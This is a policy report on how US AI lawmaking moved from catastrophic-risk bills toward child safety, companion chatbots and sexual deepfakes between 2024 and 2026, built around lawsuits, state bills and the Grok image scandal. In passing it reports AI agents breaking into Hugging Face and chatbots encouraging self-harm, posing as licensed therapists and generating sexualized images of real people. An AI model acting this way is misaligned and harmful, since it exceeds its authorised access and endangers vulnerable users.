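# How AI lawmaking turned from catastrophic risk to child safety and companion chatbots, 2024–2026

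## What were the two agendas, and what would it mean for attention to move between them?

Since 2023, lawmakers in the United States have written two kinds of law about the dangers of artificial intelligence. Frontier safety laws require developers of the most capable general models to disclose, test, report or audit for catastrophic risk. This is the risk of mass death or very large damage, for example through AI-aided weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Laws on child safety and companion chatbots deal mostly with harm to one person at a time, such as a teenager's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. The second kind also includes laws on sexual deepfakes, which are sexual images or videos of a real person made or altered with AI without that person's consent.

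Catastrophic risk drew most of the political attention in 2023. By October 2025 a senator was circulating a draft ban on AI companions for minors, and Axios' *Hawley circulating draft AI chatbot bill* (2025) reported that similar bills were gaining momentum across the country. Saying that child safety replaced catastrophic risk could mean several things, and some of them are compatible with frontier safety law doing quite well.

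A companion chatbot is an AI system that sustains a human-like relationship with a user. Legal definitions differ. California's 2025 law SB 243 covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over repeated conversations, but excludes customer-service bots. In a 2025 survey by the advocacy group Common Sense Media, cited by the education news site K-12 Dive, one in three teenagers had used AI companions for social interaction, from conversation practice to romance.

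### The catastrophic-risk agenda of 2023

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, told a Senate subcommittee that the government might require licenses and tests for AI models above a certain level of capability. CBS News' *Father of ChatGPT* reported that when asked for his greatest fear, he said that if the technology goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong". Four senators, from both parties, backed a federal agency for AI, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

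The hearing covered more than catastrophe. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's official transcript, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the chairman, Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, opens with Congress's failure to protect children on social media and calls job loss his biggest nightmare. Senator Richard Durbin recalled that a week earlier the full committee had unanimously passed four bills on the abuse of children online. The psychologist Gary Marcus described a language model that seemed to have played a part in a person's suicide, and another that coached a supposed 13-year-old on lying to her parents about a trip with a 31-year-old man. Because children were on the AI agenda from the start, their presence in a later bill does not prove that attention moved.

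A one-sentence statement published two weeks after the hearing became the main public expression of the catastrophic agenda. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced that Altman, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had signed a call to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Leaders from Meta did not sign.

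Blumenthal and the subcommittee's senior Republican, Josh Hawley of Missouri, drew on the hearings to write a plan for a statute. AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) dates the plan to 7 September. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, lists the plan's five pillars, starting with a licensing regime under an independent oversight body and ending with "Protect Consumers and Kids".

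On 30 October 2023, President Biden acted without Congress by issuing Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). It defined a class of "dual-use" models by abilities they had or could easily be modified to have, such as helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. Developers had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, this duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The order also covered workers, civil rights, privacy and fraud, so catastrophic risk was only one of its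 subjects.

Within days, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) in Britain. It warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier AI, defined mainly as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day. That definition shifts as models improve, which is workable in a non-binding declaration, but a statute needs a fixed threshold. Several American statutes set it at 10^26 computing operations used in training.

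### The veto of SB 1047 and the federal reversal

State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco tried to turn the catastrophic-risk agenda into California law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) passed both houses at the end of August. It covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, build the means to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol with tests for "critical harm". From 2026 an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year, and the attorney general could have sued over violations.

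The bill set a high threshold for critical harm. The definition covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a model that, with little human oversight, did something that would be a crime if a person did it. A final clause added other harms of comparable severity. One teenager's suicide would have fallen outside the bill, even if a chatbot had clearly played a part in it.

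Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, wrote that the tech industry lobbied hard against the bill because it would have set a de facto national standard in the absence of federal law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected more to what the bill regulated than to its aim. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialized models might prove as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he acknowledged that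 California might have to act alone.

The objection about size has technical support. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point to o1-mini, a small OpenAI model that outperformed many frontier models at coding and almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. They propose regulating the large companies instead of particular models, which keeps catastrophic risk as the subject. The objection about settings and sensitive data is weaker, because a model can help someone build a weapon through an ordinary chat window. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, complained in his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, that Newsom faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

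Newsom also said that in the previous thirty days he had signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" of AI. The European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body, counts 17 laws, mainly on deepfakes and digital likeness. Newsom could have signed both these bills and Wiener's, and he gave no hint that he had chosen between them, so they are little evidence of an early turn to personal harms. At most, signing them made the veto easier to defend. In 2025 he signed a narrower frontier safety law, SB 53.

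The federal reversal was more complete. President Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, ending the duty to report red-team results. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift in federal policy from AI safety to AI security, such as protection against cyberattacks. Trump's June 2026 order asks companies to give the government 30 days' access to new frontier models before releasing them to other trusted partners, but participation is voluntary.

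That left lawmaking to the states. Under the US Constitution, states have a general power to protect their residents' health and safety, while Congress has only the powers the Constitution lists. One of these, the power over interstate commerce, covers most of the technology industry. Valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, which is called preemption, and Congress can use it broadly or narrowly. Floor preemption removes weaker state laws but keeps more protective ones. A carve-out exempts a subject, such as child safety, from preemption. The usual argument for preemption is that state laws form an inconsistent patchwork. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that two states with the same threshold of 10^26 training operations might count those operations differently, so that a model would be covered in one state but not the other. The Senate voted down a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025.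 A preemption statute with a carve-out for child safety alone would protect state child-safety laws but leave state laws on catastrophic risk open to preemption.

### Three meanings of attention, and the room for it

"Attention" can refer to bills introduced, laws enacted, or public and press concern. These can easily differ. Introducing a bill takes little effort, and legislators file many that they do not expect to pass. The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025), a proposed federal ban on AI companions for minors that grew out of Hawley's draft, had six sponsors from both parties when it was introduced in October 2025, but it was still only a proposal in February 2026. SB 1047 passed both houses and received a great deal of press coverage, but did not become law.

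Concern is the hardest of these to measure because a survey's wording determines which priorities people compare. Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks* reports that 90% of Americans want Congress to put protecting children from AI harms ahead of growth in the tech sector. That figure doesn't measure how they rank child safety against catastrophic risk.

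Shares of bills can also mislead. Suppose a legislature has ten frontier bills and five child-safety bills one year, then ten and fifty the next. The frontier share falls from two thirds to one sixth, even though the number of frontier bills hasn't changed. To show that attention moved rather than just grew, one needs evidence that frontier bills or laws are fewer or weaker than they would otherwise have been.

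A standard argument in political science suggests why the two agendas might compete for attention. Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk argued in *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988) that every public arena, whether a newspaper or a legislative committee, has a limited carrying capacity, so problems must compete for a place in it. A legislature has only so many hearing days, staff hours and hours of floor time. But the limit applies within each institution separately, so a crowded committee in Sacramento doesn't reduce the time available to a committee in Albany. Even within California, the limit explains little about 2024, because SB 1047 had already passed both houses when Newsom vetoed it.

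John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) introduced the idea of the focusing event, a crisis or disaster that draws attention to a problem people had been able to ignore. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) defined it more precisely as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or reveals the possibility of worse harm, and that officials and the public learn of at about the same time. Hawley's draft bill of October 2025 looks like a product of such events. It followed a hearing at which parents described children harming themselves after talking to chatbots, and two weeks later he and his colleagues introduced the bill.

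Yet Marcus had told Hawley's own subcommittee about a chatbot and a suicide 29 months earlier. This fits Kingdon's view that an event seldom draws attention to a subject on its own, and needs an existing perception of the problem or other similar events. An expert's mention of an unnamed person also differs from a parent's testimony in person. Frontier safety law faces a special difficulty because it is meant to prevent the event that would create demand for it. Only a near miss, or a smaller accident that people take as a warning, could draw attention to the risk in time.

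### Four accounts of the change

*Displacement* is the claim that child-safety lawmaking takes attention or votes away from frontier safety law. If it is right, frontier bills should fail or pass in weaker form as child-safety laws increase in the same legislature. There should also be visible evidence of the trade, such as a sponsor dropping one bill to save the other, a committee running out of time, or a governor citing a chatbot law as proof of having done enough. A legislature that passes both in one session, with the frontier duties intact, is evidence against displacement. A decline in frontier law is not enough to show displacement, because it can have other causes. The frontier agenda's two heaviest losses, the veto and the rescission of Biden's order, came before the GUARD Act, and Newsom's stated objections and a change of president are enough to explain them.

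On the *addition* account, child-safety lawmaking grows without affecting frontier safety law, which has its own sponsors and responds to its own events. Frontier bills should then do about as well in states considering many child-safety bills as in comparable states that are not. If frontier bills do consistently worse in the states with many child-safety bills, or if legislators say they traded one agenda for the other, that would be evidence against the addition account.

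*Persistence under a new subject* is a claim about motives, that the same sponsors and voters want someone to govern AI and take up another justification when one stalls. It predicts that the new bills will have many of the same sponsors and use similar tools, such as audits and liability. Hawley and Blumenthal are the obvious example. They proposed licensing for AI developers in 2023, and the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025) names both among the senators behind the GUARD Act. But Blumenthal was already working on children's online safety in 2023, and the pair's framework already included protections for kids, so they may have cared about both issues all along. The case for persistence would be much weaker if the sponsors of chatbot bills were new to AI, or if the old sponsors kept filing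 frontier bills on the old grounds. Persistence is also compatible with displacement, since a sponsor who changes the subject leaves the earlier bill without an advocate.

In the *combination* account, the hopeful one for people who worry about catastrophe, frontier duties pass because someone has joined them to child protection, either in one text or through a requirement that serves both. Transformer gives the case for it. Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media wanted California to require safety audits of AI products before children use them, and similar testing, applied broadly, could also catch a model that helps with weapons. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, would prefer federal rules on transparency and auditing for frontier companies that include risks to children, because he fears that separate laws for separate risks will place conflicting demands on developers.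 If this account is right, combined bills should pass where standalone frontier bills fail. It is wrong if combined bills stall while separate ones pass, or if negotiators remove the catastrophic-risk duties to save the rest.

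## How did teenage suicides and companion chatbots become a legislative cause?

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app where people create characters and talk to them. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which owns the app, and Google, which had licensed its technology. According to *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026*, by the risk firm Moody's, hers was the first lawsuit over bodily injury from talking to an AI chatbot. By November 2026 at least twelve states had sued Character Technologies or OpenAI, and families had brought dozens of private cases. None of the cases described here has yet produced a finding that a chatbot caused a death.

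### The family lawsuits

Garcia alleged that her son felt he had fallen in love with a chatbot named after a *Game of Thrones* character. She also alleged that Character.ai neither alerted her nor offered him help when he expressed suicidal thoughts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026).

Her lawyers treated the chatbot as a defective product, partly to get around two defenses. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields online services from most liability for what other people post, and the First Amendment protects speech. A complaint about missing age checks, or about a design that encourages emotional dependence, has a better chance than one about the chatbot's words, which might have failed early on either ground. Plaintiffs had already used this approach against social media companies, and it has since won them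 a jury verdict against Meta and YouTube. In June 2026 a California judge let that verdict stand because there was substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed the plaintiff regardless of its content, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* (2026). Meta expects to win on appeal.

In May 2025 a federal judge let Garcia's main claims proceed. Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling decided. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reads it as holding that the chatbot was a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, which takes the defendants' side, says the question stayed open. Moody's account suggests both readings are possible because the judge accepted product liability for claims about features such as the lack of age confirmation, but not for the ideas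 expressed in the chats. She also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was protected speech. Judges assume this early in a case that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling did not determine why Setzer died. Character Technologies and Google settled with Garcia in January 2026, before any trial, and agreed to settle with families in other states, including Colorado, Texas and New York.

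*Raine v. OpenAI* extended the issue from companion apps to ChatGPT, the most popular general-purpose chatbot. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They alleged that ChatGPT had validated his most self-destructive thoughts, and they produced the chat logs. OpenAI denied responsibility. In a court filing quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, the company attributed any harm at least partly to Raine's "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of the product.

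More families sued in November 2025, and their lawyers asked the California courts to handle the cases together. In February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court coordinated twelve of the cases as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, without addressing the merits. The order lets one judge manage the evidence and decide shared questions, such as whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI calls it a "software based service", which could defeat the product claims if the court agrees.

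Most of the people in these cases are adults. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarizes the lawyers' motion, which described eight cases. Five concerned the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, and only two of the eight involved minors. Four relied on negligence per se, the doctrine that breaking a law can itself establish negligence, and cited California's ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) counted 13 cases in early 2026 and described most of them as brought by parents of minors. That is hard to reconcile with the twelve coordinated cases, so the think tank was probably counting a narrower set. Either way, lawmakers made child safety their cause, though the litigation they drew on also concerned vulnerable adults.

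The litigation kept growing. In April 2026 a federal judge allowed a suit over the suicide of Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former tech worker who had killed his mother, to continue alongside a state case over her death (Legal Newsline, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). In October the advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced a suit over the death of Mathias Habib, aged 15. His family alleges that ChatGPT led him through philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. The group, which represents the family, expects the case to join the coordinated proceeding.

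### The attorneys general

Kentucky Attorney General Russell Coleman sued Character Technologies on 8 January 2026 under the state's consumer-protection and data-protection laws. He asked for $2,000 per count and an order against further deceptive practices. According to Kentucky Lantern's *Kentucky AG’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth* (2026), he alleged that the chatbots encouraged suicide and self-injury, exposed minors to sexual content and posed as mental health professionals. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Kentucky Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Character.AI* adds that he faulted the company for reusing user data to tune its model and for lacking age gates and parental consent.

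Consumer-protection law works well for a state attorney general because the central question is whether the company misled its customers, which the state can prove without showing what caused a particular death.

In October Coleman released the complaint without its original redactions. It contained examples of chatbots encouraging self-harm. Horwitz (2026) cautioned in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* that the circumstances of those chats were unclear. The complaint did not give every user's age, though Kentucky alleges that at least some were children. Pennsylvania had brought its own case in May, over a chatbot that allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist.

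Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October, five days after Kentucky's new filing. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) quotes its chief executive blaming "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". The company was also losing $8 million to $9 million a month, largely on computing power and staff. Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* reports that the company hoped to resolve the state investigations and private suits together through the bankruptcy court.

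Character.AI's bankruptcy drew the states into another dispute about children. Forty attorneys general asked the court to protect young users in any sale (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers*, 2026). A coalition of 42 later opposed the sale of chat histories from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors (IBTimes UK, *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm*). On 3 December, the objecting states and a court-appointed privacy watchdog asked the court to delay a hearing on two sales worth $44.7 million by a week (Geoghegan, *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*, 2026).

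A larger group of states sued OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, and Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed in their own courts on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the eight used the same outside counsel and that their complaints share long identical passages. The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as safe, especially to parents, when it was harmful. They also accuse the company of creating a public nuisance and collecting children's data without proper consent. Oregon filed a similar suit for $2 billion on 17 November, according to *OpenAI Hit With $2B Suit From Ore. Over Kid Safety Concerns* (Konnath, 2026).

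The October complaints go well beyond child safety. They cite OpenAI's admissions about a July 2026 incident in which its AI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and Iowa's includes a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents. Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures* reports that Idaho warns of "civilizational collapse" in its complaint. The states also want courts to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values, according to Report.az's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026).

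This lawsuit fits the combination account, since officials are using a case about children to seek a limit on frontier development. It is weak evidence that the method succeeds. Adding a demand to a complaint takes little effort, and a court that finds OpenAI misled parents could easily order better warnings without restricting its research. OpenAI's spokesperson told reporters that the company had introduced protections for younger users and would keep improving them, and OpenAI offered to work with states on "realistic" policies, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026).

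### How many teenagers use companions, and what the companies changed

The most cited figure on use comes from the 2025 Common Sense Media survey, which found that 72% of American teenagers aged 13 to 17 had used an AI companion at least once, and about half used one at least a few times a month. The survey described companions as digital friends or characters that one can text or talk with at any time, unlike assistants that mainly answer questions or do tasks. But a teenager who does homework with ChatGPT and also confides in it could reasonably answer either way. The 72% also includes teenagers who tried a companion once out of curiosity, so it is weak evidence of dependence.

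Federal attention increased in August 2025, when Reuters published an internal Meta policy that allowed the company's chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with minors. According to *AI Companions & Harms to Children*, by Nguyen, Meyer and Levine, Senator Hawley then opened an investigation, 44 attorneys general warned the large AI companies that they would hold them accountable, and the Federal Trade Commission began an inquiry into companion chatbots. In September 2025, the commission ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they tested their products for harm to children and limited use by minors. It issued the orders under its power to conduct studies, so they did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

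The companies changed their products while these cases and inquiries were under way. Character.AI stopped users under 18 in the United States from having open-ended chats and told the Kentucky Lantern that this went much further than the law required. OpenAI added parental controls and break reminders, then released a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, with stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations. Many of the allegations therefore concern products that have since changed, though whether they changed enough is disputed. Oregon's complaint cites tests by Common Sense Media in which the teen version offered no crisis resource for a quarter of the more than 200 prompts that called for one. That figure appears in Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026), an account hostile to the suit.

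### What is known about causation

A complaint gives only one side's case. A settlement ends the dispute without deciding who was right, and companies settle for many reasons, including the cost of a trial and the prospect of a grieving parent testifying before a jury. The growing number of suits shows that more families and officials blame chatbots and that lawyers think they can win, but it doesn't measure how many deaths chatbots caused.

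A teenager's use of a chatbot before dying by suicide does not show that the chatbot contributed to the death. If 72% of teenagers have used companion chatbots, and the chatbots had no effect on suicide, one would still expect roughly seven in ten teenagers who died by suicide to have used one. To estimate an effect, researchers would need to compare similar teenagers with different amounts of companion use, and follow enough of them to detect a rare outcome.

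The families' best evidence includes a written record, in the Raine case, of what the chatbot told a boy who had disclosed that he was suicidal. Oregon's complaint alleges that the chatbot discouraged him from a step that might have led someone to intervene. If the logs are complete and in context, they show a serious failure at a moment when a different reply might have helped. The Common Sense Media tests support the same conclusion and don't depend on one person's history. Tech Justice Law says that police found no family or emotional cause for Habib's death. That would weaken one alternative explanation, but the claim comes from the family's lawyers, and the police could have missed something.

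But suicide usually has several causes, and a person may turn to a chatbot because they are already in crisis. There is also some evidence of benefit. Maples and colleagues (2024), in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, and 3% said that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. Those 30 students were reporting on themselves, the survey had no comparison group, and it could not have reached anyone who had died.

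The experimental research covers adults and outcomes milder than suicide. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) randomly assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation for four weeks. Those who chose to use the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it. But the study did not randomly assign the amount of use, so lonely people may simply have used the chatbot more.

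The evidence that chatbots have responded dangerously to some suicidal users is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence that they raise the number of suicides. The first kind of evidence is enough to justify many of the proposed laws. A legislature can reasonably require a chatbot to refer a suicidal user to a crisis line without knowing how many deaths this will prevent. A ban on companion chatbots for all minors needs more evidence, since it would also take away whatever benefit some minors get from them.

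### From complaint to bill

Parents took the cases from court to Congress. Megan Garcia and Matthew Raine, Adam's father, testified before Hawley's subcommittee in September 2025, and parents later stood with the senators when they introduced the GUARD Act. The chat logs made this testimony unusually concrete because senators could read the exchange Raine described, whereas a parent who blames social media has to argue from a feed that nobody else saw.

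The complaints also gave legislators a list of things to regulate. Because Garcia's lawyers had to attack the chatbot's design to get past Section 230 and the First Amendment, they named features that a company could add or remove. A drafter can turn "the app did not check ages" into a duty to do so. The Future of Privacy Forum surveyed the provisions of the early 2026 bills and found that the bills closely mirrored the themes of the Garcia and Kentucky cases.

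| Criticism in the lawsuits | Matching provisions in state bills and laws |
|---|---|
| Human-like design that creates emotional dependence | Limits on manipulation or on features that prolong use: Washington HB 2225, Oregon SB 1546, Iowa SF 2417, Georgia SB 540 |
| No age checks or parental controls | Age verification: Georgia SB 540, South Dakota SB 168. Parental consent or monitoring: Arizona HB 2311 |
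| No help for users who express suicidal thoughts | Crisis referrals: California's SB 243, New York's S-3008C and almost every bill advancing in 2026 |
| Chatbots that pose as therapists or doctors | Bans on diagnosing patients or claiming a license: Virginia HB 669, Tennessee HB 1470 |
| Use of children's data to train models | Limits on training and advertising: Utah HB 438 |

The Los Angeles Times credits the lawsuits with prompting California's legislation, and the order of events there fits. Their influence is less clear in Kentucky, where a legislative task force recommended in 2025, before Coleman sued, that lawmakers consider protecting minors from AI. The bills' resemblance to the lawsuits doesn't prove that the lawsuits produced them, because advocates and lawmakers had also spent years on children's online safety, and several of the provisions, such as age checks and parental controls,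 had already appeared in social media bills.

The bills also did not address one of the most direct criticisms, the Raines' complaint that ChatGPT failed to disengage from conversations about suicide. The Future of Privacy Forum found no bill that would require a chatbot to end a risky conversation automatically or that would limit the length of a session. Most would require only a crisis referral once a user had expressed distress. This requirement is cheaper for companies and easier to defend against a First Amendment challenge, although some legal doubts remain about compelling chatbot operators to make disclosures.

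Statutes also support lawsuits. Nebraska's complaint against OpenAI relies partly on the state's Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act, according to Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. Some of the new bills, including Oregon's SB 1546, would add a private right of action, which lets harmed individuals sue under the law themselves. Each such law makes it easier to bring a case, and each new case may supply another parent willing to testify. Attorneys general can also act without a new statute. Kris Kobach of Kansas said the states were "not going to hold our breath" for federal legislation.

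## What did sexual deepfakes add to the case for AI law?

The victim of a sexual deepfake has a simpler case than a family suing over a chatbot, because the image itself is the harm and a court can look at it. The family has to show that the chatbot contributed to a death.

Lawmakers acted early on sexual deepfakes. California gave victims a right to sue in 2019, three years before ChatGPT came out. In May 2025, President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which made it a federal crime to publish a sexual deepfake of someone in order to harm them. That same month, a judge let Megan Garcia's case against Character Technologies proceed.

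### Why deepfakes reached the statute book first

Sexual deepfakes had identifiable victims, including celebrities and schoolchildren, while the catastrophes that SB 1047 aimed to prevent had none. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 621 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), an analysis of a bill to strengthen the 2019 law, mentions the deepfakes of Taylor Swift that spread across social media in 2024. It also describes a Beverly Hills middle school where five students were expelled for making and sharing fake nude photos of classmates.

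Legislators in California and Minnesota could also base deepfake laws on their states' existing laws against sharing real intimate images without consent. SB 1047's drafters had much less precedent to draw on when they defined critical harm and designed a system of safety protocols and audits.

Few organized groups opposed the deepfake bills. The committee named only one opponent of AB 621, the technology trade group TechNet. The bill's supporters included the California Police Chiefs Association, the state's Catholic Conference and the American Association of University Women. On its page *AB 621*, the California Family Council, a conservative group that also backed the bill, counts 344 votes for it and none against across all the recorded votes. Part of the reason is that the likely targets, websites that sell fake nudes, have few public defenders, whereas SB 1047 would have imposed duties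 on some of California's best-known companies.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, first introduced the Take It Down Act in 2024, according to ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* (2026). First Lady Melania Trump campaigned for it. The Senate passed it without a recorded vote on 13 February 2025, and the House passed it by 409 votes to 2 on 28 April.

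The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without consent, whether the image is real or a "digital forgery". A forgery counts only if a reasonable person could not tell it from an authentic image. If the person shown is an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the publisher intended or caused harm, that the person had not voluntarily exposed what the image shows in a public or commercial setting, and that the image is not a matter of public concern. If the person is a minor, prosecutors must prove an intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone sexually. The maximum prison term is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor. The Act also criminalizes threats to publish, but not making a deepfake and keeping it private.

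The Act also created a duty for platforms, which had a year to prepare. Since 19 May 2026 a victim has been able to demand that a platform remove an image, and the process works as follows:

1. The victim, or someone acting for them, sends a signed request that identifies the image, gives contact details and states a good-faith belief that its publication was not consensual.
2. The platform must remove the image as soon as possible, and within 48 hours at the latest.
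3. Within the same time, the platform must make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies.

The duty covers public websites and apps that mainly host users' content, along with sites that regularly publish nonconsensual intimate images. IAPP's *Take It Down Act* says the duty probably also covers messaging and gaming platforms. Broadband and email providers are exempt. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the duty, even against nonprofits, and can seek up to $53,088 per violation.

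The FTC's early enforcement consisted mostly of warnings. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, reminded 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, of the deadline, the FTC (2026) announced when enforcement began. The agency then warned 12 "nudify" websites, which use AI to undress people in photos, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026). The FTC told these sites that its letter was not a formal finding that they had broken the law. In September, the agency was still asking victims to report platforms that missed the 48-hour deadline (FTC, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026).

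In October the FTC sued a company that had allegedly defrauded sextortion victims of more than $60 million. But Money Talks News' *Young Men Were Sextorted* lists only other laws as the basis for that case. The Justice Department has gone further against publishers, seizing websites in June that had published deepfake nudes of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026).

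### The Grok scandal

In December 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave every user of its chatbot Grok a tool for generating and editing images. People on X, Musk's social network, could have Grok alter a photo of a real person with a prompt such as "put her in a bikini", according to SpaceDaily. Within days, sexualized images of women and children had flooded X.

The most cited estimate of the scale comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit. Its researchers randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok generated over 11 days, starting on 29 December, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. They classified 12,995 images in the sample, or 65%, as sexualized, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That share implies about 3 million sexualized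 images in total. The researchers also estimated that about 23,000 images showed children. This figure implies only about 100 such images in the sample, so chance alone could make it a fifth too high or too low.

The figure of 3 million covers sexualized images whether or not they were illegal. The researchers' definition of "sexualized" included people in underwear or swimwear, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. They did not look at the original photos or the prompts, or determine whether anyone had consented, according to Particle News' *Report says Grok flooded X with 3 million sexualized images*. The New York Times (2026) estimated more conservatively that there were at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women. It also found that Grok's output over a few days exceeded the collections of sexualized deepfakes on other websites.

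In August 2025, the Consumer Federation of America and 15 other groups asked the FTC and every state attorney general to investigate Grok's "spicy" mode, which could produce nude videos, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Consumer advocates demand probe into xAI's Grok Imagine platform*. Their warning came months before the scandal, but it took millions of images to make the danger a political priority, as the theory of focusing events would predict.

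X restricted the feature on 14 January 2026. But NBC News found that Grok was still digitally undressing real people in April, according to Engadget's *Judge refuses xAI's request to stop a Minnesota law banning 'nudify' apps* (2026).

The TAKE IT DOWN Act was of limited use in January. Its ban on publishing sexual deepfakes was in force, but victims could not yet demand removal within 48 hours. The Act also does not require anyone to stop a chatbot from generating such images.

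State officials targeted the AI products themselves. In May, Minnesota banned AI nudification tools. On 23 November the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon, both Democrats, sued several of Musk's companies under consumer-protection law. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) quotes Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, as alleging that weak safeguards "were not a failure but a feature". Musk's AI company, by then part of SpaceX, replied that it had promptly tightened its protections after "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that those people should be prosecuted. The two sides disagree about who is responsible when a user asks for an illegal image and the product supplies it.

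### From the person who makes an image to the service that enables it

A 2019 California law let victims sue people who created and shared a sexual deepfake, or who shared one that someone else had made. But suing users one at a time can do little about a market as large as the one for nudify apps. The Legal 500's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026), a law firm's article, puts downloads of these apps at 483 million by April 2026.

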